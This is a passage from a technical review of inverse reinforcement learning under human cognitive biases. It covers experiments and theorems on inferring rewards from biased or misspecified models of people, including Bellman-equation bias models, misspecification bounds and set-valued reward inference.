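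Hyperbolic discounting explains all three episodes with less noise. In this explanation, the person prefers the cafe, took the detour to avoid temptation, and lapsed when they chose donuts. Evans and colleagues calculated a probability of 0.59, give or take 0.05, that the person prefers the cafe.

Odds of about 1.4 to 1 are weak evidence, though they support the opposite conclusion from a count of the choices. They also depend on the prior, since the probability rises above 0.59 if the observer initially considers high noise less likely. The three episodes can't be used to determine how likely high noise was to begin with.

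### Agreement with human judges

To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew which restaurants were open, and saw two earlier episodes suggesting that the walker preferred the cafe. They then saw a new walk and rated four explanations of it, taken from the most common answers in a pilot study. People rated giving in to temptation highest for the walk that ended at the donut shop, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour. They thought it less plausible that the walker wanted variety, a long walk or simply a donut.

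In the second experiment, people were told nothing about the walker's preferences or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 for one walk and 40 for the other. The program and the people ranked the same three kinds of explanation as most plausible for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. The program ranks temptation lower because temptation explains the walk only if the rewards fall within a narrow range, like the 20 to 40 in the example above.

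In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and said which restaurant the walker preferred. The cafe got 54% of the answers, which Evans and colleagues compare with the program's 59%. This is weaker support than it looks, because if each person answered once, 54% is 27 of the 50 people, which could easily happen if everyone guessed. The two percentages also measure different things, since 50 people who were each 59% sure of the cafe would all have named it.

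Agreement with human judges shows that the program captures how people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour. That has some value, because Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people rely on shared normative assumptions in these explanations, and a program that reaches the same conclusions has presumably picked up some of them. But agreement does not show that the conclusions are true. If people attribute others' behaviour to temptation too readily, a program that agrees with them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

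Judges can do well when there is a known answer. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), judges had to infer which of two goals a person valued more, when that person might not understand one feature of the environment. At least 98% of judges answered correctly in three of the four scenarios, and 70% did in the other, where the person did not understand the feature. A model that inferred both the reward and the person's simplified picture of the task gave answers similar to the judges'. The answers of a model that inferred only the reward had a correlation of 0.757 with the judges' answers, which could easily occur by chance with four scenarios.

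### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan and colleagues simulated biased people rather than using judges, so they knew the true reward function and could measure how much probability the observer gave it. They point out that asking real people for their reward functions would not help, since the researchers would need to know which biases affect the answers.

Besides the limited planning depth and the illusion of control described earlier, their changes to the Bellman equation include optimism, which replaces the true transition probabilities with

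$$P^{\omega}(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\; e^{\,\omega\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')]}$$

A positive $\omega$ makes good outcomes seem more likely than they are, and a negative $\omega$ makes them seem less likely. If two outcomes worth 1 and 0 are equally probable, someone with $\omega = 1$ acts as if the better one had a 73% chance.

Loss aversion changes the reward instead. The person plans with $f(R)$ in place of $R$, where

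$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+r) & r \ge 0 \\ -c\,\ln(1+|r|) & r < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $c = 2$, a gain of 3 only just makes up for a loss of 1. A third change, which they call extremal, alters how rewards add up over time:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max\big\{R(s,a,s'),\; (1-\alpha)R(s,a,s') + \alpha V(s')\big\}$$

When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the person cares about the best single moment of an experience and hardly at all about how long it lasts.

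The main experiment used 20 randomly generated environments with ten states and two actions each. Three states carried rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the person's bias and its exact strength, watched 3, 15 or 30 actions, and updated its probabilities by exact Bayesian inference, so any error came from the behaviour rather than from an approximation. The score was the log loss, $-\ln P(\text{true reward function} \mid \text{actions})$, averaged over many runs, with lower scores being better. An observer who learned nothing would give all 64 reward functions equal probability and score $\ln 64 = 4.16$.

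With enough data, Chan and colleagues found that every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a perfectly rational person. They had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from. After 30 actions, the observer learned most from optimism with $\omega = 3.16$, followed by an illusion of control in which the person treats outcomes as nearly equally likely, and then Boltzmann noise with a constant of 10. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The comparison used the best of several strengths tried for each bias, so it shows that biases can help inference, but not that people have them at the strengths that help.

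### The driving experiment

Chan and colleagues repeated the test with a simulated driver who wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars while staying close to a target speed. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed. Assigning equal probability to all four weights would give a log loss of $\ln 4 = 1.386$.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability on the true weight |
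|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The observer learned almost nothing from the driver with the longest horizon, because that driver merged between the two cars however much it cared about speed. Drivers with shorter horizons also merged if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot.

Two distinguishable manoeuvres would produce almost exactly these losses. If two of the weights lead to overtaking and two to merging, the observer learns only which pair contains the true weight, and the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. If one weight leads to overtaking and the other three to merging, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 = 0.824$. Shorter horizons helped here because the four weights happened to fall on both sides of the point where the driver leaves the road.

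Chan and colleagues also tried a faster method that returns a single best estimate of all the reward weights. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when their proportions match exactly, was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 for the three horizons. A car optimising these estimates would get 94%, 98% and 86% of the best possible return. So the most accurate estimate did not produce the best driving, and a very poor one still did fairly well in this task. The method started its search from the true weights, which a real observer would not know.

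### Why a biased person can reveal more

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ it is

$$I\big(R;\,p(R)\big) = H(R) - H\big(R \mid p(R)\big)$$

where $H(R)$ is the observer's uncertainty before seeing the policy $p(R)$ and $H(R \mid p(R))$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No method of inference can reduce the average log loss by more than this. The information is high when different reward functions lead to different behaviour, and it is zero when they all lead to the same behaviour. Rational people often behave alike because one action is best for a wide range of rewards.

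Chan and colleagues prove that the gap can be as large as possible. Suppose one action is worth 0 and the other is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4. A rational person always takes the second action, so an observer can't learn which of the four values it has. A Boltzmann-rational person with a constant of 1 sometimes takes the first action, but does so less often when the second is worth more. They take the second action 73%, 88%, 95% or 98% of the time, depending on its value, so an observer who knew the exact frequency would know the value.

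This matters if the observer wants to do more than copy the person. Copying the rational person is ideal as long as nothing changes. But if the second action becomes risky, the observer needs to know its value to decide whether it is still worth taking, and the rational person's behaviour never revealed that value.

The observer also has to know the planner. If the constant might be 1 or 2, a frequency of 88% could mean a value of 2 with a constant of 1, or a value of 1 with a constant of 2. Some biases hide information even when the observer knows the planner. For example, the choices of the person in the first section who looks one step ahead do not depend on the far option at all. A known bias helps when it makes behaviour more sensitive to the rewards being inferred.

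### When the observer has the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume Boltzmann rationality whatever the person's actual bias, with a constant of 10 in the random environments. This made reward inference far worse than any of the biases did when the observer knew about them. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

An observer can score worse after seeing evidence than before, because log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. The prior gives the true reward function a probability of 1 in 64, for a loss of 4.16. An observer who misreads a systematic error as a preference may lower that probability to 1 in 1,000, for a loss of 6.9, and seeing more of the same behaviour lowers it further.

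The observer did not need to know the bias exactly. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Assuming a related type of bias could also help. When the person looked a fixed number of steps ahead and the observer assumed that they discounted the future too steeply, or the reverse, the inferred rewards were still better than under the Boltzmann assumption. A later section on error bounds discusses how far such results generalise. Chan and colleagues add that an observer still needs a precise model to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one.

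Knowing which bias to model may leave much of the model undecided. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), there are several ways to turn hyperbolic discounting into a planner, and the two studies here use different ones. Evans and colleagues divide each reward by $1 + kd$, so the discount depends only on the delay $d$. Chan and colleagues use a one-step formula that divides by $1 + kV$, so the discount depends on the size of the future value $V$.

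A simpler alternative is to keep the Boltzmann formula and fit its constant to the person. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tried this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), using simulated people with three of the same biases. They first gave each person four known reward functions and used 20 responses to fit the constant. They then inferred an unknown reward function from five new responses. The fitted constant gave better results than a constant of 1 for short-sighted people and those with the extremal bias, but made no difference for optimists. An observer who knew the true bias often did much better than one using the fitted constant.

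The reasons for failure differed. For optimists, the best-fitting constant varied from one reward function to another, so calibration on known rewards did not carry over to new ones. For very short-sighted people, the constant was stable and the formula fitted their behaviour closely, but it fitted about equally well with every reward function the researchers sampled.

### Estimating the strength of a bias

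In their main experiments, Chan and colleagues gave the observer the strength of the bias. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the observer estimate the strength along with the rewards. Their simulated users compared actions by a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Some users followed expected utility, which weights each outcome by its true probability. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give too much weight to rare events and feel losses more than gains. The most risk-sensitive users treated a 1% chance as about 12% and a loss of 1 as a loss of 3.

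The observer that assumed prospect theory did substantially better with the users who followed it, and the observer that assumed expected utility did better with the rest. Modelling a bias that people don't have therefore makes the observer do worse, because it uses data to estimate parameters it doesn't need. The measure of success was how close the observer's action came in value to the one the simulated user would choose. This measure rewards acting on the user's exaggerated fear of rare collisions, so a robot meant to correct for that fear would need a different one.

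*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* discounts suspect judgements instead of decoding them. A language model estimates the probability $D$ that a person's choice between two answers reflects a cognitive bias, and the rationality constant for that choice becomes

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\tau - D)}}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply trust falls around it. With $k = 10$ and $\tau = 0.5$, a choice with a 10% probability of bias gets a constant of 0.98 and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02, so the second has almost no influence on the learned reward. The test data were questions designed to provoke biases, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. Models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed constant.

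This method doesn't need an account of how each bias works, but it does need some labelled examples. The language model's verdicts were backwards for certain biases, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find and reverse them. The method also loses the information that Chan and colleagues found valuable in biased choices, because it gives those choices no weight.

### Tests on people

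Real feedback contains systematic errors of the kind these models describe. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 211 people learned how a navigation task worked and then read instructions that changed their understanding of it. Their feedback changed with their beliefs about the task, whether they were comparing two routes, correcting a route or deciding when to switch the agent off. An observer who assumed they understood the task correctly could mistake such a change for a change in what they wanted. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a method Gong and Zhang proposed in 2020 that infers a person's beliefs about how the environment works along with their rewards. The trial shows that people make errors such a method could correct, but it does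 not measure how much the method would improve the inferred rewards.

Researchers can measure that by giving people a reward function and asking them to act on it. Ghosal and colleagues did this with seven people, who navigated a grid with slippery controls and compared pairs of routes. When the observer learned from the navigation, fitting the rationality constant to each person's responses on four reward functions improved inferences about a fifth. It made little difference for the comparisons, where people were already close to optimal. The sample was very small, and the researchers fitted only the amount of noise.

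A larger set of experiments instead changed the people to suit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rewards in a delivery game, with −1 for each move, +1 for a coin and +50 for reaching the destination. People then compared short clips of play. In one model of their choices, they compare each clip's partial return, which is the sum of its rewards. In another, they compare regret, which here means how far the moves in a clip fall short of the best ones available. A clip of driving away from the destination and picking up a coin has a higher partial return than an equally long clip of driving straight towards it, but also more regret.

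When the interface displayed one of these quantities beside each clip, people's choices followed the corresponding model more closely than a control group's did. The rewards learned with that model also led to near-optimal play more often, except for a tie for partial return with the largest training sets. Displaying the quantity requires knowing the reward function, so this was only a proof of concept.

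The researchers then trained people to work out the quantity themselves, with ten people in each group. Both groups followed their assigned model more closely, but the learned rewards improved only for regret. They were comparatively poor for partial return, so a closer match between people and model did not guarantee better rewards. When people trained in one game and then judged clips from another, only the partial-return group still followed its model more closely than the controls. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired, because regret is harder to compute.

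Chan and colleagues had similarly suggested training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, so that their behaviour would reveal more about the reward. These experiments make it plausible that people could learn to do this, but no one has tested whether the observer would then infer the reward more accurately.

Outside such experiments, researchers don't know the true rewards, so they can only test whether a bias model predicts behaviour better. Kim and colleagues used existing public data on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. They compared a standard IRL method with one that limits how far ahead people look and lets that limit vary with the situation. In held-out episodes, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 54.9% to 64.7% for the pedestrians and from 62.9% to 71.8% for the drivers. A method that copied people's actions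 without inferring rewards did better still, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

The inferred rewards changed much less. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods' rewards for each participant and found an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeated runs of the same method gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. Modelling limited foresight therefore changed the rewards only slightly more than retraining did, and most of the gain in prediction came from a better account of how people turn rewards into actions. Because the true rewards are unknown, the study cannot show which method's rewards are closer to them.

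Observers can also fail to list the right bias. Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) had people learn from choices that produced both immediate and delayed information about rewards, with all the money paid at the end of the study. People gave too much weight to the immediate information, and the bias grew as the experiment went on. An observer that models hyperbolic discounting would probably attribute this to impatience, although none of the choices affected when anyone was paid.

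## How accurate must the model of the person be?

Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 actions correctly. An observer who knows about the goal and exactly how the person plans will predict all 100. But if the second observer is slightly wrong about the planning and expects the person to take two days off, that observer will predict only 98 correctly. A method that keeps whichever explanation predicts best will then choose the wrong reward.

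*Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) uses this example to argue that a large change in the model of a person may hardly affect how well it predicts, especially when the goal is far off. One could object that more detailed predictions would favour the true explanation, because people working towards a goal do a task differently from people who enjoy it. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable, but point out that language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words had predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure. They suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the reward and focusing on getting those right.

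No model of a person will be exactly right. In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of bias can do more harm than ignoring the behaviour altogether, but they did not show whether a nearly correct model is good enough.

### A tiny bias with a large effect

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied an observer who picks the reward parameters $\theta$ that make the observed actions most probable. They measured the error in the assumed planner by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person's real one:

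$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_a \pi^*(a)\, \ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ gives the person's actual probabilities and $\tilde\pi$ gives the ones the observer assumes. The divergence is zero when they match and large when the person often does things that are very unlikely under the model.

Their first result is discouraging. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers if $\theta$ is near 1. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, sees a single choice very close to 1, and infers that $\theta$ is near 1.

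The observer's model is correct except that a person with $\theta$ below 0.001 is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from one tiny interval around the observed choice. If the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, someone who wants low numbers lands in it about 6 times in 10,000, while someone who wants high numbers lands in it less than twice in a trillion choices. The divergence is only about 0.01, because even people who want low numbers rarely land in the interval. But an observer who knew about this quirk would conclude that the person wants low numbers, the opposite of what the first observer inferred.

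Hong and colleagues prove that such a person exists for any environment with continuous actions, any assumed planner, any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, however small. For that person, the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

The person in the proof is defined after the data are collected, with the quirk placed exactly where the observed action fell. In 10,000 choices, the person in the example would choose an action in the interval about six times and otherwise behave as the model predicts. Misleading an observer who has seen many actions requires a separate interval around each one, and a real person would almost never make a long run of choices that all fell inside such intervals. Hong and colleagues also consider the construction unlikely to matter in practice.

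### Conditions that limit the error

Their second result is a bound on the average error over the datasets a person might produce:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. The right side is a constant times the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the states the person visits, so halving the divergence halves the bound.

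The bound needs two conditions. First, an observer with the correct planner must find a single best-fitting reward function, which excludes the ambiguities described earlier, such as potentials. Second, both planners must be strongly log-concave, meaning that the log-probability of any action, plotted against $\theta$, bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$.

Hong and colleagues explain log-concavity as a kind of consistency. If an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But they also give a simple navigation task that breaks the condition, because going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between.

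The bound comes from an argument that assumes plenty of data. On average, no model fits the person's choices better than the true one. At the true reward, the assumed model fits worse than the true model by exactly the divergence, so choosing a different reward can improve its fit by at most that amount. Plotted against the reward, the assumed model's fit is a dome with curvature $c$. If the true reward is at distance $x$ from the peak, its fit is at least $cx^2/2$ below the peak, so $cx^2/2$ cannot exceed the divergence.

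For example, suppose someone chooses between two options whose values differ by $\theta$. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with a constant of 1, but the person also leans slightly towards the first option by default. At the true $\theta$ of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, the model predicts that they will take the first option 80% of the time, but they take it 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.037. The observer infers that $\theta$ is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, which is an error of 0.81.

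If $\theta$ ranges from −3 to 3, $c$ is about 0.021 and the bound allows an error of up to 1.9. If $\theta$ ranges from −6 to 6, $c$ falls to 0.0011 and the bound allows an error of up to 8.2. $c$ shrinks because people who strongly prefer one option choose it almost every time, so their choices barely change when the preference gets stronger.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two specific errors. If the person has a discount rate $\gamma^*$ and the observer assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the average divergence is at most

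$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\;|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. There is a similar bound for a person who is wrong about the transition probabilities. Both grow in proportion to the mistake, but they can be extremely loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the formula gives 500. Even a model that gave one chance in a million to everything the person did would have a divergence of no more than 14.

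### Gridworlds and a lunar lander

Since the bounds are loose, the experiments are better evidence of how large the errors usually are. In the first set, a simulated person crossed a small grid towards a goal with an unknown reward. They could stop early at a waypoint worth 1, they risked getting stuck in lava, and 30% of their moves went in the wrong direction. The observer assumed the person was noisily optimal and understood all this. But the person either underestimated the chance of slipping, which made them too keen on the goal, or discounted too steeply, which made them too keen on the waypoint. In all three layouts, a small divergence came with a small error in the inferred reward.

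Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from how the player flew. The pattern was the same both when the simulated player misjudged the sideways thrust and when it had not finished learning the game.

The test on people used flights from ten players and a policy trained to imitate them all. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The observer started with a nearly optimal model of the player and mixed in more and more of the imitation policy. As the mixture got closer to the human policy, the error in the inferred position fell, and no small divergence produced a large error.

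This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Mixing in the right answer moves the model directly towards the truth, whereas a psychologist who improves a model of planning may correct one error and leave or introduce others. The observer also had to infer only one number in each experiment.

### Which mistakes are harmless?

Skalse and Abate ask instead which wrong models always lead to an acceptable reward function. Suppose the observer assumes a planner $f$ and the person's actual planner is $g$. The observer sees the policy $g(R)$ and infers some reward function $R'$ that explains it, so that $f(R') = g(R)$. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to misspecification with $g$ if

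- every such $R'$ is equivalent to the true $R$;
- $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can;
- $f$ would identify the reward function up to equivalence if it were correct;
- $f$ and $g$ are different.

Two reward functions can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The answers below build on results from *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023).

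| Planner the observer assumes | Actual planners that still give the right optimal policies | Actual planners that still give the right ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any that give every action some chance and the best actions the highest | Only Boltzmann-rational ones with a different constant |

The Boltzmann assumption can be quite inaccurate and still work if the observer only needs to know what is best. The observer treats the most frequent action as the best one, so the exact frequencies don't matter as long as the person does what is best more often than anything else. The person in the first section who looked only one step ahead doesn't meet this condition, because they took the worse option nine times in ten. If the observer also needs to know which of two imperfect policies is better, the assumption must be correct except for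 the value of its constant.

The result is much worse when the discount rate or transition probabilities are wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard planners are not robust to arbitrarily small errors in either, even if the observer only needs the right optimal policies. The one exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next, which makes the discount rate irrelevant.

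A made-up example shows why. Someone with a discount rate of 0.99 is offered a deal in which they pay now and receive something one step later. They accept it 27% of the time, so under the Boltzmann formula with a constant of 1 the deal is worth −1 to them. The observer wrongly assumes a discount rate of 0.98. Two of the many reward functions that fit are

- a cost of 1 now and nothing later, which is worth −1;
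- a cost of 981 now and a reward of 1,000 later, which is worth $-981 + 0.98 \times 1000 = -1$.

At the person's actual discount rate, the deal is still worth −1 under the first reward function, but under the second it is worth $-981 + 990 = 9$. An assistant that had learned the second function would accept a deal the person is right to refuse. The 0.01 error in the discount rate matters so much because it is multiplied by 1,000, and nothing in the person's behaviour limits how large that multiplier could be.

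Wrong transition probabilities cause a similar problem. Behaviour reveals only the average reward of an action over its possible outcomes, so higher rewards on the other outcomes can balance a huge penalty on one. If the probabilities are slightly off, the penalty and rewards no longer balance. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), concludes that a slightly wrong model of the person can produce a badly wrong reward function.

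### Why the two analyses sound so different

Hong and colleagues end on an optimistic note and Skalse and Abate on a pessimistic one, but their theorems are compatible.

The two papers differ most in what they assume the observer already knows. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best, which rules out the example of the deal. In their experiments, the observer knew everything about the reward except the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the reward could not include a hidden 1,000. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and point out that in most real cases several fit equally well.

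The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between the reward parameters. As described earlier, assuming the wrong Boltzmann constant rescales all the inferred rewards, which can put them far from the true ones without changing how they rank policies. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close together but make opposite actions optimal. Skalse and Abate therefore remove differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as scale and potentials, before measuring distance. They prove that if this distance is small, optimising one reward function instead of the other loses little, and that if it is large, a lot could be lost. Hong and colleagues chose their measure because an observer may not know where the reward will be used, and in some environments even a small disagreement causes a large loss.

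Hong and colleagues bound an average error for the true reward, while Skalse and Abate require success for every reward function. A planner that fails Skalse and Abate's test might still do well for the rewards people actually have. Skalse and Abate say that most of their analysis still holds under natural generalisations of their definitions. They also criticise log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined.

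I think the optimistic result is the better guide when a designer knows the form of the reward and has only a few numbers to fill in, such as how much a driver cares about speed. It also fits Chan and colleagues' finding that modeling the right type of bias with the wrong strength is often better than modeling none. The pessimistic result is more relevant to learning what people want in general, where no one can list the unknown parameters in advance.

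### Watching someone who is still learning

Both analyses compare one fixed planner with another, but people often get better at a task while being observed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of a film service whose user tries several genres before learning that they like thrillers. The service has data on what the user watches but not on how much they enjoy it.

The paper's weaker assumption is that the user's total regret after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. The service can then guess that the user's latest choice is the best option, without knowing how the user learns. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total regret from following these guesses is at most $1 + f(T)$. In an environment with several states, the service guesses the user's latest action in each state, and the 1 in this bound becomes the number of states.

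The service cannot learn how the user ranks the options they don't choose. Someone who watches a thriller every night may dislike everything else, or may like all genres equally. They have no regret in either case, so no method can keep the error in the inferred rewards from growing in proportion to $T$, as the paper proves. If the service loses its thrillers, it has no basis for suggesting a replacement.

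To recover all the rewards, the paper assumes that the user makes Boltzmann choices based on their current estimates, and that the errors in these estimates add up to at most $f(T)$. The service takes the overall frequency of each choice and converts it to a reward with the log-odds formula. Early choices are misleading, but they make up a smaller and smaller share of the total. After $t$ choices the error in any reward is, with probability $1-\epsilon$, at most about

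$$\frac{2}{\kappa\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\mathcal{A}|\,T/\epsilon)}{t}} \;+\; \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{f(t)}{t}$$

where $\kappa$ is the probability of the rarest choice. The first term comes from the limited number of observations and the second from the user's own mistakes. Both shrink over time as long as $\kappa$ does not become too small.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. With three genres, a constant of 1, 10,000 choices and a rarest genre that the user picks 5% of the time, the first term of the error bound alone is 2.1 at 95% confidence. A reward difference that large would make someone choose one genre about eight times as often as another. The real error could be much smaller. The service also has to know $\beta$ and fix the overall level of the rewards. The paper leaves open whether a method can guarantee a close match to the user's eventual choice probabilities.

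### Returning a set of rewards

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make no assumption about why people fall short of the best behaviour, only about how far. The observer watches several people and declares a limit $\epsilon_k$ for each person $k$. It then keeps every reward function $r$ that satisfies

$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

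Here $d_k$ records how often person $k$ takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The maximum is over everything a person could do in that environment. Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, because otherwise shrinking them all would satisfy any limit.

Suppose a person choosing between two options picks A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the limit on lost reward is 0.1, the reward for A can be anything from 0.44 to 0.75. If it were above 0.75, the person would lose more than the limit by choosing B so often. If it were below 0.44, they would lose more than the limit by choosing A so often. This range includes values for which B is slightly better. Adding a second person who always picks A, with a limit of 0.05, raises the lower end to 0.475.

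Each new person can only shrink the set of candidate reward functions, and the true reward function always stays in it if the declared limits are correct. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove two guarantees about how close this set gets to the set of reward functions that make the truly optimal policy optimal. The first applies when some weighted mixture of the people's behaviour is close to optimal and the limits are small. The second applies even if everyone performs badly, provided that for every seriously wrong reward function, someone's limit excludes it. This condition requires limits with very little slack.

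The researchers tested the coverage idea on a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, using simulated travellers who each knew only one shortcut. The observer inferred a reward function, and the researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under that function. As the number of travellers rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that assumes noisy rationality, it barely dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method gave high rewards to the long routes that most travellers took. In a test with a small language model, five simulated demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the learned scores ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

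A set of possible reward functions is harder to act on than a single one. The set also always includes the reward function that values everything equally, under which nobody can make a mistake. The researchers therefore select the reward function that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a policy known to be poor, such as acting at random. In the two-option example with only the first person, this gives A a reward of 0.75. The method also assumes that all the demonstrators want the same thing, because it looks for one reward function that satisfies every limit.

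Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the limits must come from something other than behaviour. If A is worth 0.9 to the first person, their mistakes lose them 0.16 in value, so a declared limit of 0.1 rules out the true value of A. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that observers who don't know the limits start with generous ones and gradually tighten them while checking performance on separate data.

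## Can a decision algorithm be learned without naming the bias first?

An observer can avoid naming a bias by specifying how much reward people lose through their mistakes, but many reward functions usually remain possible. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, the algorithm a person uses to turn rewards into actions. They trained a neural network to imitate it, then used the network in reverse to infer the rewards behind new behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both the planner and the rewards, so Shah and colleagues looked for modest assumptions that might be enough and tested them on simulated people.

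### Assumptions in place of a bias

They first assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, so someone who underestimates the danger of slipping in one maze will underestimate it in the next. The assumption is meant to exclude planners that consist of a separate rule for every situation, like the indifferent planner.

This assumption is hard to make precise, because a long list of separate rules is technically a single planner too. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Shah said he could not write down a formal definition. His code used one neural network for every environment and relied on the tendency of such networks to learn simple functions. The paper calls the single-planner assumption strong, since people probably use different shortcuts for different kinds of task.

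A shared planner does not solve the problem of negation, since someone could pursue the opposite of what they want in every maze. Shah and colleagues therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- the observer knows the person's reward function in some of the environments;
- the person is close to optimal.

Both are normative assumptions, but they are much less specific than saying that someone discounts hyperbolically.

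Filan mentioned that economics experiments can establish exactly how much someone values a reward by paying them in lottery tickets. Two tickets double the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who wants to win, whereas 200 dollars may not be worth twice as much as 100. Expected value is therefore the standard for what a ticket is worth, even to someone who misjudges probabilities.

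### A planner built from network layers

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments that reduce an error. A planner can learn this way only if it is differentiable, meaning we can calculate how a small change in its settings or in the rewards would change its output. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) showed how to build such a planner from the parts of an image-recognition network.

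Value iteration is the procedure described earlier in which an optimal planner applies the Bellman equation again and again. On a grid, a move can only lead to a nearby square, so the value of an action is a weighted sum over neighbouring squares. A convolutional layer computes exactly this kind of sum, using the same small filter of weights at every position. One repetition is

$$Q_k(s,a) = \sum_{\delta}\big[\,w^R_{a,\delta}\,R(s+\delta) + w^V_{a,\delta}\,V_{k-1}(s+\delta)\,\big], \qquad V_k(s) = \max_a Q_k(s,a)$$

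where $\delta$ runs over a square and its neighbours, and $w^R$ and $w^V$ are the filter weights for rewards and future values.

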